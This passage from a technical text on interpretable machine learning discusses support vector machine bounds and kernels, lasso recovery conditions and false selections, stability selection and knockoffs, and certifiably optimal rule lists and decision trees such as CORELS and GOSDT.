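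The bound is more informative on real digits. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, one for each digit, on 60,000 images. The classifier for the digit 1 had 989 support vectors, which suggests an error of at most 1.6%, and it misclassified 0.14% of 10,000 test images. The classifier for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors, a bound of 4.6% and an actual error of 0.63%. The bounds were about seven to twelve times the actual error but still low enough to be useful.

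These comparisons go beyond the theorem, which is about averages over many possible training sets. Cortes and Vapnik found it remarkable that the bound held even when computed from the number of support vectors in a single training run. Worrell warns that the result does not imply a correlation between the number of support vectors and the error of a particular classifier.

The margin also limits the number of leave-one-out errors. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Generalization error of SVM*, if a machine trained without a support vector misclassifies it, that vector's dual weight must be at least 1/D², where D is the diameter of a ball that contains all the data. The dual weights of a hard-margin machine sum to ‖w‖², which is 1/margin², so there can be at most D²/margin² such errors. This bound is much like the perceptron's mistake bound, and it can be smaller than the number of support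 vectors when that number is large and the margin is wide.

Worrell also proves a bound for a single trained classifier, which holds with high probability when some linear boundary makes no errors. Its main term is 4r‖w‖/√m, where r is the largest norm of any example. If r is ten times the margin, this term is 40/√m, so it takes more than 1,600 examples to bring it below 100% and 160,000 to reach 10%. With a realistic amount of data, a bound like this will often be too weak for an analyst to learn anything about the model from it.

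All these results assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A max-margin classifier can have few support vectors and still rely on a misleading feature that happens to separate the training classes well.

### Kernels

A straight boundary is too simple for many problems. One remedy is to compute new features from the old ones, such as squares and products, and look for a straight boundary in the larger feature space. For two inputs, the map

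φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²)

turns circles and ellipses around the origin into flat boundaries. With hundreds of inputs and higher powers, however, the number of new features soon becomes too large to compute.

Kernels avoid this computation. The dual uses the examples only through the dot products xᵢ · xⱼ, and for the map above φ(x) · φ(z) = (x · z)². It is therefore enough to replace every dot product by the kernel K(x, z) = (x · z)², and no one ever has to write out the new features. The classifier becomes the sign of

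Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

with a term for each support vector. Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−σ²‖x − z‖²), which is 1 if x and z are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

A function is a kernel if it equals a dot product in some feature space, and Mercer's theorem gives a condition for this. With such a kernel, the optimization problem is still convex, and the optimality certificate, the uniqueness results and the leave-one-out bound carry over. Cortes and Vapnik tested polynomial kernels of increasing degree on 7,300 images of digits from US mail, each 16 by 16 pixels.

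| Degree of polynomial | Dimensions of feature space | Support vectors per classifier | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 200 | 12.0% |
| 2 | about 33,000 | 127 | 4.7% |
| 4 | about 10⁹ | 165 | 4.3% |
| 7 | about 10¹⁶ | 190 | 4.3% |

Raising the degree from 2 to 7 multiplied the number of dimensions by hundreds of billions but added only 63 support vectors on average, and the test error didn't rise. The guarantee therefore worked very well for controlling error.

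Algorithmic transparency does much less for someone who wants to read the model itself. A linear machine has one weight per input feature, but a kernel machine has one per stored example. In a simple Gaussian case with a positive example at (2, 0), a negative one at (0, 0) and σ = 1, b is 0 by symmetry and both dual weights are about 1.02. Moving a new case from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2 (with x₂ = 0) raises its score from 0 to 1, but moving it further to x₁ = 4 lowers the score to about 0.02, because the case is now far from both examples. The effect of x₁ depends on where the case is, so no single number can summarise it.

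Polynomial kernels have weights in their feature space. An analyst could in principle compute all 33,000 of them for degree 2, but for degree 7 there are about 10¹⁶.

Looking at the support vectors can also mislead. Cortes and Vapnik quote a remark from a benchmark study that their classifier would do just as well if the same random permutation scrambled the pixels of every image. A dot product doesn't change when both images have their pixels rearranged in the same way, so the classifier has no information about which pixels are neighbours. A person looking at the support vectors sees loops and strokes, so "it resembles these images" is a true account of the classifier's decision, but probably not in the sense the person has in mind.

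### Noise and the number of support vectors

A person might still be able to read a few hundred stored examples, but the classifier needed so few for the digits partly because the data contain little noise. People seldom disagree about whether an image is a 3. In many other problems, such as predicting which borrowers will default, two cases with the same features can have different outcomes, so even the best possible classifier makes errors, at a rate called the Bayes risk.

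Steinwart (2003) proved lower bounds on the number of support vectors as the sample grows, in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Steinwart showed that for a standard soft-margin machine with a Gaussian kernel, the fraction of training examples that are support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. If the Bayes risk is 10%, about 20% of the training examples end up in the model, or 2,000 out of 10,000 and 200,000 out of a million.

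The lower bound in this result follows from the cap on the dual weights. In Steinwart's scaling, each weight is at most 1/n for n examples, and the weights must sum to at least the average slack. As n grows, the average slack approaches twice the Bayes risk, because the best possible scores are close to +1 or −1 and an example on the wrong side then has a slack of 2. At least 2 × Bayes risk × n examples must therefore have nonzero weight to reach that sum. Proving that no more are needed requires further conditions, including that the regularization penalty shrinks slowly enough as n grows.

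Changing the loss doesn't lower the fraction of examples that become support vectors. If the machine penalises squared violations, the fraction tends to the share of cases with any noise, which is at least twice the Bayes risk. With an ordinary squared error it tends to 1, so nearly every example becomes a support vector. The fraction falls to zero only when there is no noise, and Steinwart shows this for a variant that fixes b at 0.

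This growth harms the error bound less than it harms readability. In the limit, the bound equals twice the Bayes risk, which is the lowest error any classifier can have, so the bound is at most twice the true error. But an analyst at the lender would have to read a list of 200,000 past customers, and more data would make the list longer.

### Tools for explaining support vector machines

Researchers have built many tools to explain support vector machines after training. One is the nomogram, a chart that gives each feature its own scale of points, which a reader adds up to get the prediction. This works for a linear machine or a kernel that is a sum of separate terms for each feature, but not directly for a Gaussian kernel over all the features, because the resulting score is not such a sum.

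Rule extraction replaces a support vector machine with a set of if-then rules. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues group the methods by how much of the machine they use. Some build rules from the support vectors alone, some add the boundary, and others also use the training data, for example by clustering each class and drawing boxes or ellipsoids around the clusters. One team used fuzzy rules, which allow vague terms, because long lists of conditions are hard to understand.

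The extracted rules are a new model and do not inherit the guarantees of the old one. Suppose a machine's boundary is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Rules of the form "x₁ is above this value and x₂ is above that value" can only approximate it with a staircase. A short list of rules will misrepresent the machine near the boundary, and a long list will be too hard to follow to serve as an explanation. The optimality certificate does not show how often the rules and the machine agree, so someone has to measure it.

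Other tools were for linear machines, where the weights are already available. In drug discovery, researchers coloured the atoms of a molecule by the weights of a linear machine to guide chemists modifying compounds. In neuroimaging, a team argued that studies that looked only at the weights neglected the margin, and devised a statistic that accounts for it.

All this work suggests that people still had questions about their models even when they knew the solution was unique and optimal. The evidence is not conclusive, because people also make charts to explain logistic regression, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count as transparent. Rule extraction is stronger evidence than the charts, since it is hard to see why anyone would replace a model they could already read. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found no explanation method for support vector machines dated after 2017. They suggest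 that interest had moved to deep learning, or that "these models are already understood". The second suggestion seems to conflict with their verdict that support vector machines need explaining after the fact.

### Are support vector machines transparent?

Surveys disagree about whether support vector machines are transparent. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mark them as failing all three levels of transparency and describe them as more opaque than ensembles of decision trees. Gohel, Singh and Mohanty (2021), in *Explainable AI*, list them with logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours among the transparent methods, and say these methods satisfy all three levels and justify their predictions with "local weights of features".

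Neither classification separates linear machines from kernel machines, and doing so resolves much of the disagreement. A linear machine with five features has one weight per feature, and a person can compute its prediction by hand in a minute. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class a single perceptron as simulatable, and a linear support vector machine makes its predictions the same way. Gohel and colleagues' phrase about feature weights fits a linear machine, but it is wrong for a Gaussian machine with thousands of stored examples, which has no such weights and whose predictions nobody could compute by hand.

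The choice of kernel does not affect a support vector machine's algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense. Linear and Gaussian machines both solve a convex problem whose optimum can be checked, and theorists can predict how many training examples a Gaussian machine will store. Denying that a Gaussian machine is algorithmically transparent is therefore hard to defend, unless the term refers to how the model computes its predictions.

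## Sparse linear models and when they find the right variables

A support vector machine gives most training examples a weight of zero, but it normally uses every feature. The lasso, a form of linear regression that Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, gives some features a weight of zero. If it keeps 8 of 500 features, a person can work out a prediction by hand. Showing that the other 492 have no bearing on the outcome requires a recovery guarantee, and the assumptions behind such guarantees often fail.

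### How the lasso produces zeros

Statisticians usually call features variables and weights coefficients, with the symbol β. The lasso chooses the coefficients that minimise

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

The penalty uses the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, where ridge regression uses the sum of squares.

The zeros are easiest to explain when the columns of X are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The least-squares coefficients are then z = Xᵀy, and apart from a constant the objective is

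Σⱼ [½(βⱼ − zⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|]

Each coefficient appears in only one term, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. Suppose zⱼ is positive. For βⱼ > 0 the slope of the term is βⱼ − zⱼ + λ, which is zero at βⱼ = zⱼ − λ. If zⱼ is no larger than λ, the slope is positive for every positive βⱼ, and the lowest point is at exactly βⱼ = 0. The same argument works for negative zⱼ with the signs reversed, so

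β̂ⱼ = sign(zⱼ) · max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0)

This operation, called soft thresholding, turns least-squares coefficients of (3, 0.5, −1.2) into (2, 0, −0.2) when λ = 1. Ridge with the same λ would halve all three, to (1.5, 0.25, −0.6). The absolute-value penalty can push a coefficient all the way to zero because its slope stays the same right up to that point. The squared penalty flattens near zero, so it shrinks coefficients but never pushes them all the way there.

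The lasso therefore both shrinks coefficients and selects variables (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). Hard thresholding sets all but the largest entries to zero (*Between hard and soft thresholding*, 2018), so it selects without shrinking. If it kept two entries, it would give (3, 0, −1.2). The lasso's shrinkage, such as the reduction of 3 to 2 here, causes most of the false selections described below.

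When the columns are correlated there is no such formula, but the problem is still convex, and the KKT conditions identify a solution:

- xⱼᵀ(y − Xβ̂) = λ · sign(β̂ⱼ) if β̂ⱼ is not zero
- |xⱼᵀ(y − Xβ̂)| ≤ λ if β̂ⱼ is zero

As with a support vector machine, an auditor can check these conditions without retraining the model. A zero coefficient means that the variable's inner product with the residuals is at most λ in absolute value. If λ is at least as large as every |xⱼᵀy|, all the coefficients are zero. As λ falls, variables enter the model and occasionally leave it again. Statisticians call this sequence of solutions the lasso path.

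*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* also presents a 2008 theorem that connects the penalty to errors in the data. Suppose each column of X may contain an unknown error of length up to c, and we want the coefficients that minimise the worst-case residual length ‖y − Xβ‖. The worst error in column j points along the residuals and lengthens them by c|βⱼ|, so the problem amounts to minimising ‖y − Xβ‖ + c‖β‖₁. On this reading, a variable gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the fit by more than errors in measuring it could worsen the fit.

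### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose a linear model with a few nonzero coefficients generated the data. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, studied when the lasso will select exactly the variables with nonzero coefficients, and get the signs of those coefficients right, as the number of examples grows. They found that this depends mainly on the correlations between the variables.

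We can derive the condition by ignoring noise. Let X₁ hold the relevant variables, with true coefficients β₁, and let X₂ hold the irrelevant ones. If the lasso selects only the relevant variables and gets their signs right, the KKT conditions require X₁ᵀ(y − X₁β̂₁) = λ sign(β₁). Since y = X₁β₁, the residuals must be λX₁(X₁ᵀX₁)⁻¹sign(β₁). They are not zero, because the lasso has shrunk the coefficients. For the irrelevant variables to stay out, their products with these residuals must be no larger than λ. Dividing by λ gives the condition, which Zhao and Yu state with a strict inequality for each irrelevant variable:

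|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

Here C₁₁ = X₁ᵀX₁/n contains the products among the relevant variables, and C₂₁ = X₂ᵀX₁/n those between irrelevant and relevant ones, for n examples. The condition concerns the coefficients we get when we predict an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones by least squares. After we reverse the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative true effect, their sum must lie between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition, because the relevant variables must not represent an irrelevant one too well. Since λ has cancelled out, no choice of penalty can make the lasso reliably find the right variables if the condition fails, and neither can more data with the same correlations.

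Their smallest example has two relevant variables, x₁ and x₂, which are independent with variance 1, and an irrelevant variable

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e

where e is independent noise with variance 1. If the true effects are 2 and 3, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, x₃ entered the path first and never left. If the effects are −2 and 3, the total is 0, and a suitable λ gives the right model.

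The penalty causes this failure. Replacing two thirds of a unit each of x₁ and x₂ with one unit of x₃ lowers the total contribution to the ℓ1 norm from 4/3 to 1 but slightly worsens the fit. With true effects of 2 and 3, plenty of data and a penalty of λ = 0.1n, the lasso coefficients are about (1.7, 2.7, 0.3). Halving the penalty only halves the false coefficient on x₃, to 0.15.

Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient when the number of variables is fixed. The necessary and sufficient versions differ only in cases where the totals approach 1 as the data grow. If the totals stay below 1 by a fixed margin, the probability of selecting the right model approaches 1 exponentially fast for suitable penalties.

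An analyst can't check the condition directly, because it depends on which variables are relevant and on the signs of their effects. A cruder test uses only the number of relevant variables, k. The condition holds if all correlations between variables are below 1/(2k − 1) by some fixed proportion. For k = 10 the limit is about 0.05, but with 100 examples even independent variables typically have chance correlations of about 0.1.

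To see how often the condition holds, Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes, with all true effects positive.

| Share of variables that are relevant | 8 variables | 32 variables | 128 variables | 256 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 100% | 83.1% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
| 1/4 | 72.7% | 22.3% | under 1% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 33.8% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

These matrices are a harsh test because they have the correlations of a sample with only as many examples as variables. The results still matter for anyone who uses the lasso on observational data, where nobody designed the variables to be uncorrelated. Another simulation used 32 variables, 5 of them relevant. The lasso almost always found the right signs somewhere on its path when the total was below about 0.8, and rarely when the total was above 1.3.

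### How many examples recovery takes

With independent variables the condition holds in the limit, but a finite sample contains chance correlations. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many examples are enough to make them harmless. For k relevant variables among p uncorrelated Gaussian variables, the lasso needs

n > 2k log(p − k) + k + 1

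where log is the natural logarithm. Above this threshold the probability of recovery tends to 1 for large problems, provided that λ shrinks at a suitable rate and the true effects aren't too small. Below the threshold it tends to 0, however the analyst sets λ.

The formula follows from the residuals that shrinkage leaves behind. Each irrelevant variable's product with those residuals, divided by λ, is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance k/(n − k − 1), if λ is large enough for the noise in y to be negligible. The largest of these p − k numbers is about √(2 log(p − k)) standard deviations from zero, and it must stay below 1. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for n gives the threshold.

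For 18 relevant variables among 1,000, the threshold is about 267 examples. Increasing the number of candidates to a million raises it only to about 516, but doubling the number of relevant variables to 36 (still among 1,000) raises it to about 532. The threshold therefore grows much faster with the number of relevant variables than with the number of candidates. In Wainwright's simulations with 128 to 512 variables, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted threshold, and more steeply for the larger problems.

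### False variables on the lasso path

In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) studied data in which the relevant variables should be easy to find. They generated 1,010 examples of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which were relevant, each with a true coefficient of 4, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With ordinary least squares, the 200 largest estimated coefficients were virtually certain to belong to the 200 relevant variables.

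The lasso did much worse. Across 100 repetitions, it had selected an average of only 32 relevant variables when the first irrelevant one entered. By the time it had selected all 200 relevant variables, it had also selected between 22 and 54 irrelevant ones, which made up 15% of its selections on average.

The calculation behind Wainwright's threshold predicts this quite well. With k = 200 and n = 1,010, the standard deviation of the scaled products is √(200/809), or about 0.5. Roughly 4.5% of normal values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, which amounts to 36 of the 800 irrelevant variables. Because the lasso shrinks every relevant coefficient, the residuals still contain part of each relevant variable's effect, which Su and colleagues call "shrinkage noise". With 200 of these leftover effects, some irrelevant variables will correlate with their sum by chance. Making the true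 effects larger doesn't help, because keeping the irrelevant variables out then requires a larger λ, which increases the shrinkage.

They also proved that this is a general limit. Suppose that, as the problem grows, the number of examples and the number of relevant variables both stay in fixed proportion to the total number of variables. Then a curve gives the minimum share of false selections for each share of relevant variables found. With probability tending to 1, no point on the path falls appreciably below this curve, except at the very end, where λ is close to zero. This holds even without noise, and even if the analyst chooses λ after looking at the data.

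Su and colleagues' theorem does not contradict Wainwright's, whose guarantee fails for noisy data in these proportions. His threshold requires relevant variables to become an ever smaller share of the total. Su and colleagues argue that their result also matters for sparser problems, and give an example with 250 examples, 1,000 variables and 18 large effects. By the time the lasso had found all 18, an average of 13.4% of its selections were false. But 250 examples is slightly below the full threshold of 267, so Wainwright's theorem gives little reason to expect success. The example is better evidence of poor recovery near the threshold than of a flaw in how his theorem describes sparser problems.

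A penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients doesn't shrink the coefficients that stay in the model, and in the limit it can separate relevant from irrelevant variables perfectly if the effects are strong enough. But the resulting optimization problem is not convex, and solving it can take exponential time. One drawback of the lasso's convexity is that the lasso makes selection errors that penalizing the number of coefficients avoids.

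### Correlated variables

Ridge splits the weight equally between two identical variables. The lasso solution isn't unique, because every split with the same total and no opposite signs has the same ℓ1 norm. All the solutions give the same predictions on the training data, but they may select different variables.

Near-duplicate variables usually give a unique solution, but the variable it selects can change from sample to sample. Suppose two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.99 and only the first affects the outcome, with a coefficient of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1. The variable with the larger inner product with the outcome enters the path first. This is the irrelevant variable in about 24% of samples with 100 examples, and in about 1% with 1,000. The irrepresentable condition holds in both cases, since 0.99 is less than 1. A guarantee about what happens as the number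 of examples grows without limit can therefore be true even when an analyst with 100 examples has about a one in four chance of naming the wrong variable.

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting several models instead of one. If x₁ and x₂ are near-duplicates, and so are x₃ and x₄, a model needs one variable from each pair, which gives four equally reasonable choices. The paper aims to find such stable sets and tell the reader which variables are substitutes. It uses the subspaces that the variables span, which are almost the same for near-duplicates. This describes part of the near-optimal set. The longer answer loses some of the appeal of a sparse model, but it gives the reader a better idea of which variables the data can distinguish.

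### Sparsity against stability

An algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any test case by at most a small amount. Ridge regression has this property. If the data are bounded and the penalty grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n, the largest possible change shrinks like 1/n. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves that a sparse algorithm cannot be uniformly stable.

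For the lasso, the argument uses duplicate variables. Suppose that in each of 1,000 examples two variables both equal 1 and the answer is 2, and that λ = 100. The lasso gives the variables a total weight of 1.9 and can put all of it on either one. If we add one example in which the first variable is 0, the second is 10 and the answer is 0, the only solution is (1.9, 0), which predicts the new example perfectly. If we remove that example, (0, 1.9) is also a solution, and it predicts 19 instead of 0 for the removed example.

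More data don't prevent the jump from 0 to 19, which is still possible with 10,000 copies of the original example and λ = 1,000. With the same values of λ, removing the odd example also changes ridge's prediction, by about 3.3 with 1,000 examples but only 0.5 with 10,000. Ridge has to keep some weight on both variables, and one example among 10,000 can't change those weights much.

The problem remains even without a tie. When there is a tie, a solver could avoid the problem by returning (1.9, 0) both times. But if we multiply the second variable by 1.0001 in the original examples, the penalty slightly favours that variable and the tie disappears. The unique solution then puts all the weight on the second variable, and adding the odd example gives a new unique solution with almost all the weight on the first. The argument applies to any algorithm that uses one of two redundant variables and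 drops the other, which is what people usually want from a sparse model.

Sparsity gives an analyst a short list of variables to read, and uniform stability ensures that no single record has a large effect on the predictions. The theorem that these conflict rules out a stability guarantee for every dataset, since one badly behaved dataset is enough to violate uniform stability. An analyst can still find that a given selection is stable. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* gives sufficient conditions for the lasso to be robust to small changes in a particular dataset.

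### Stability selection and knockoffs

One way to check a selection is to repeat it on parts of the data. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) run the lasso on many random subsamples, each half the size of the dataset, and keep the variables the lasso selects in a large share of the runs. The method bounds the expected number of false selections.

A later variant by Shah and Samworth, which *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes, draws the subsamples in pairs with no examples in common. This makes it easy to derive such a bound. Suppose that each run selects q of the p variables on average, and that an irrelevant variable has at most the chance q/p that random guessing would give it. Its chance of appearing in both halves of a pair is then at most (q/p)². If it appears in a share π of all runs, it must appear in both halves of at least 2π − 1 of the pairs. By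 Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), for π above ½. Adding up over at most p irrelevant variables gives

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 1,000 variables, 20 selections per run and a cut-off of 90%, the bound is half a false variable.

This result depends on the assumption about random guessing. In Zhao and Yu's example with effects of 2 and 3, the irrelevant x₃ will enter nearly every run, so it will pass any cut-off. Meinshausen and Bühlmann partly address this by varying the penalty on each variable at random from run to run. They prove that this version finds the right variables in the limit even in some cases where the irrepresentable condition fails. Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If two of them each appear in about half the runs, neither reaches the 90% cut-off, and the method may drop both although the model needs one.

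*On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) measures how much the whole set of selected variables varies between subsamples, rather than how often each variable is selected. It also cites a comparison in which stability selection was more stable than the plain lasso in most scenarios.

Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false variables among those selected. At a level of 10%, an analyst who selects 100 variables can expect at most 10 of them to be false.

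The knockoff method adds a fake copy of each variable, called a knockoff, built without using y. The knockoffs have the same correlations with each other as the originals do, and each has the same correlation with every other original as the variable it copies. The lasso then runs on originals and knockoffs together. A relevant variable should usually enter the path before its knockoff, but an irrelevant one is equally likely to enter before or after. The number of knockoffs that enter before their originals is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant originals enter before their knockoffs. If 40 originals and 3 knockoffs enter ahead of their counterparts above some cut-off, the estimated share of false selections is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The extra 1 makes the estimate slightly cautious, which the proof requires.

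This guarantee holds for any finite sample and doesn't need the irrepresentable condition, but it assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise and at least as many examples as variables. It also doesn't ensure that the relevant variables are found. If a variable has a near-duplicate with a correlation of 0.99, its knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with it, so even a relevant variable may fail to enter clearly ahead of its knockoff.

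A later version, model-X knockoffs, allows more variables than examples and makes no assumption about how the outcome depends on them, but the analyst must know the variables' joint distribution. *Controlling the false discovery rate in high-dimensional linear models using model-X knockoffs* (2025) combines this version with p-values. Its simulations include datasets of 200 and 500 examples in which no variable is relevant. This is a demanding test because every selection is false, so a false discovery rate of 5% means selecting nothing in 95% of datasets.

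### What a zero coefficient means

A variable with a zero coefficient doesn't enter a linear model's calculation, so if it changes and the other variables stay the same, the prediction stays the same. This holds whatever data the model was fitted to, and it is why sparse models are easier to simulate by hand.

A variable whose lasso coefficient is zero may still affect the outcome. In the soft-thresholding example, the lasso changed a least-squares coefficient of 0.5 to 0 only because it was smaller than λ. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, that least-squares coefficient would be five standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a real effect.

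A model's predictions can still be related to a variable whose coefficient is zero. A lender's model might give age a coefficient of zero but use the number of years since the applicant opened a first bank account. The lender could then refuse mostly young applicants, even though changing the age on a form would make no difference.

Even when a sparse linear model did generate the data, how reliable a zero coefficient is depends on λ. In the experiment with 200 relevant variables, an average of 168 of them still had coefficients of zero when the first false variable entered. Once the lasso had found all 200, every remaining zero was correct, and the errors were among the nonzero coefficients. An analyst with real data can't tell from the coefficients alone which situation applies.

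## Sparse decision trees and rule lists proved optimal

The lasso avoids a hard search by penalising the size of the coefficients instead of their number. For decision trees and rule lists, researchers have built algorithms that do this kind of search. The algorithms minimise training error plus a fixed penalty for each leaf or rule, and a completed run proves that no tree or list of the permitted kind has a lower total.

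### Why greedy trees carry no guarantee

A decision tree applies a test to the input, then another that depends on the result, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Standard algorithms such as CART and C4.5 grow the tree greedily from the top. At each step they pick the test that best separates the classes at that point, without going back to change earlier tests, and afterwards they prune branches that help too little.

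Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 0 or 1 equally often, and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ. A third feature, x₃, agrees with the outcome 60% of the time for every combination of x₁ and x₂. Splitting on x₁ or x₂ alone leaves both branches evenly divided between the classes, so a greedy algorithm starts with x₃. After that, splitting on either x₁ or x₂ alone still doesn't help. The algorithm either stops with two leaves and a 40% error, or continues until it separates the classes with eight leaves. A tree that splits on x₁ and then x₂ makes no errors with only four leaves. Pruning can't recover this tree from the larger one, because it removes splits from the bottom and the unnecessary split is at the top.

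The user of a greedy tree also can't tell how far it is from optimal, as Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, compares a greedy tree with an optimal one on a standard benchmark called Monk 2. The greedy tree, built by CART, has 16 leaves, and the optimal tree has 9.

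Checking every tree is not feasible. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, according to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). Finding the best tree is also NP-hard, as is finding the linear boundary with the fewest training errors.

### How a bound discards whole families of rule lists

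A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules. The first rule that applies makes the prediction, and a default covers the cases where none applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe an algorithm called CORELS, which takes a supplied set of conditions and looks for the list that minimises

R = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

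With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

CORELS searches by branch and bound. It starts from the empty list, extends partial lists one rule at a time, and keeps the best complete list found so far. Before extending a partial list, it computes a lower bound on R by counting the errors the rules already make on the examples they cover and adding λ for each rule. Later rules apply only to the remaining examples, so they can't undo those errors.

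Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and λ = 0.01. The best list so far has three rules and makes 100 errors, so its R is 0.13. What CORELS does with a partial list of two rules depends on how many errors those rules make:

- With 115 errors, the bound is 0.115 + 0.02 = 0.135. This is above 0.13, so CORELS discards every list that begins with these two rules. If there are 46 conditions to choose from, that removes 81,400 lists of three to five rules in one step.
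- With 105 errors, the bound is only 0.125. But any extension needs another rule, which raises the bound to 0.135. CORELS evaluates the two-rule list as it stands and discards its extensions.
- With 85 errors, the bound for any extension is 0.115. If some of the uncovered examples have identical features but different outcomes, every list must get some of them wrong. If there are at least 20 such errors, the bound rises to 0.135 and CORELS again discards the extensions.

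Further theorems reduce the number of lists to search. A rule that covers less than a share λ of the examples can't belong to an optimal list, because deleting it would raise the error rate by less than it lowers the penalty. When several lists contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS extends only the most accurate one. For six rules, this leaves one order out of up to 720. Without this step, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size.

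When the search has no lists left to extend, the best list so far is optimal. This certificate of optimality means that no list built from the supplied conditions has a lower R on these training data with this λ, though others may tie with it. It is a convergence guarantee for a non-convex problem. An auditor can confirm that a support vector machine is optimal from a few equations, but the proof for a rule list is the entire search, so the auditor has to repeat it or trust the software.

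The search can take a long time. Angelino and colleagues timed CORELS on the task of predicting whether New York police would find a weapon when they frisked or searched someone, using 29,595 records and 46 conditions.

| λ | Rules in the optimal list | Time to find it | Total time, with proof | Lower bounds computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 s | 0.61 s | 70,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 s | 70 s | 7.5 million |
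| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 s | 1,600 s | 150 million |

There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose and order ten of 46 conditions, so the bounds eliminate nearly all of the work. Most of the remaining time is spent proving the model optimal. With λ = 0.01, CORELS found the final model in 0.008 seconds and then spent 70 seconds proving that no better one existed.

### Predicting reoffending with three rules

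The best-known result from CORELS concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had published records from Broward County, Florida, and Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 that were complete. The task was to predict whether a person would face a new charge within two years. With λ = 0.005, this list was typical of the results:

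1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Seven of ten training splits gave this list or an equivalent one, and the other three added a rule for ages 23 to 25. The lists were right in 66.5% of test cases on average. COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions, was right in 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between splits. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting that nobody would face a new charge would be right for 54% of the people in the data.

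Because the list is short, Angelino and colleagues could use it to investigate a charge of racial bias. CORELS never chose a condition about race, even when they supplied such conditions. Its lists still produced false alarms more often for black people than for white people, as COMPAS did. The researchers suggest that age and criminal record may explain the gap, since black people in these data were younger on average and had longer records.

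This comparison did not need the certificate, because one simple list with good test accuracy, found by any method, shows that a simple list can match COMPAS. Greedy methods also did about as well on these data. The certificate would have mattered if CORELS had found only a poor list, because it would have shown that no list of that length made from those conditions fits the training data well. With a poor list from a greedy method, the algorithm might just have missed a better one.

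### Optimal trees

GOSDT, the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, finds provably optimal trees, as CORELS does for rule lists, with a penalty of λ multiplied by the number of leaves. Many other methods solve the whole problem with a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer optimisation, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes, but such solvers tend to be slow. GOSDT instead divides the problem into subproblems, one for each group of examples that could reach the same branch. The best subtree for a group depends only on which examples are in it, so GOSDT solves each subproblem once, even when many sequences of questions produce the same group.

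For each group, GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best possible objective. Making the group a single leaf gives an upper bound, and the penalty for one leaf plus the unavoidable errors gives a lower bound. The bounds for a split are the sums of the bounds for its two sides. GOSDT can drop a split as soon as its lower bound exceeds another split's upper bound, without fully solving either.

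The earlier example with three features is small enough to prove optimality by hand. With λ = 0.01, the tree that splits on x₁ and then x₂ has an objective of 0.04, and a tree with no splits has an objective of 0.51. Any first split, including one on x₃, leaves both classes present in both branches. A branch that stops there adds at least 0.21 to the objective because of its errors, and a branch that splits again has at least two leaves, which add 0.02. Each branch therefore adds at least 0.02, so no tree can have an objective below 0.04, and proving this doesn't require building the eight-leaf tree.

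If the user stops GOSDT early, it reports the gap between the bounds. A gap of 0.02 means that no tree has an objective more than 0.02 below the current tree's, a guarantee that CART does not provide.

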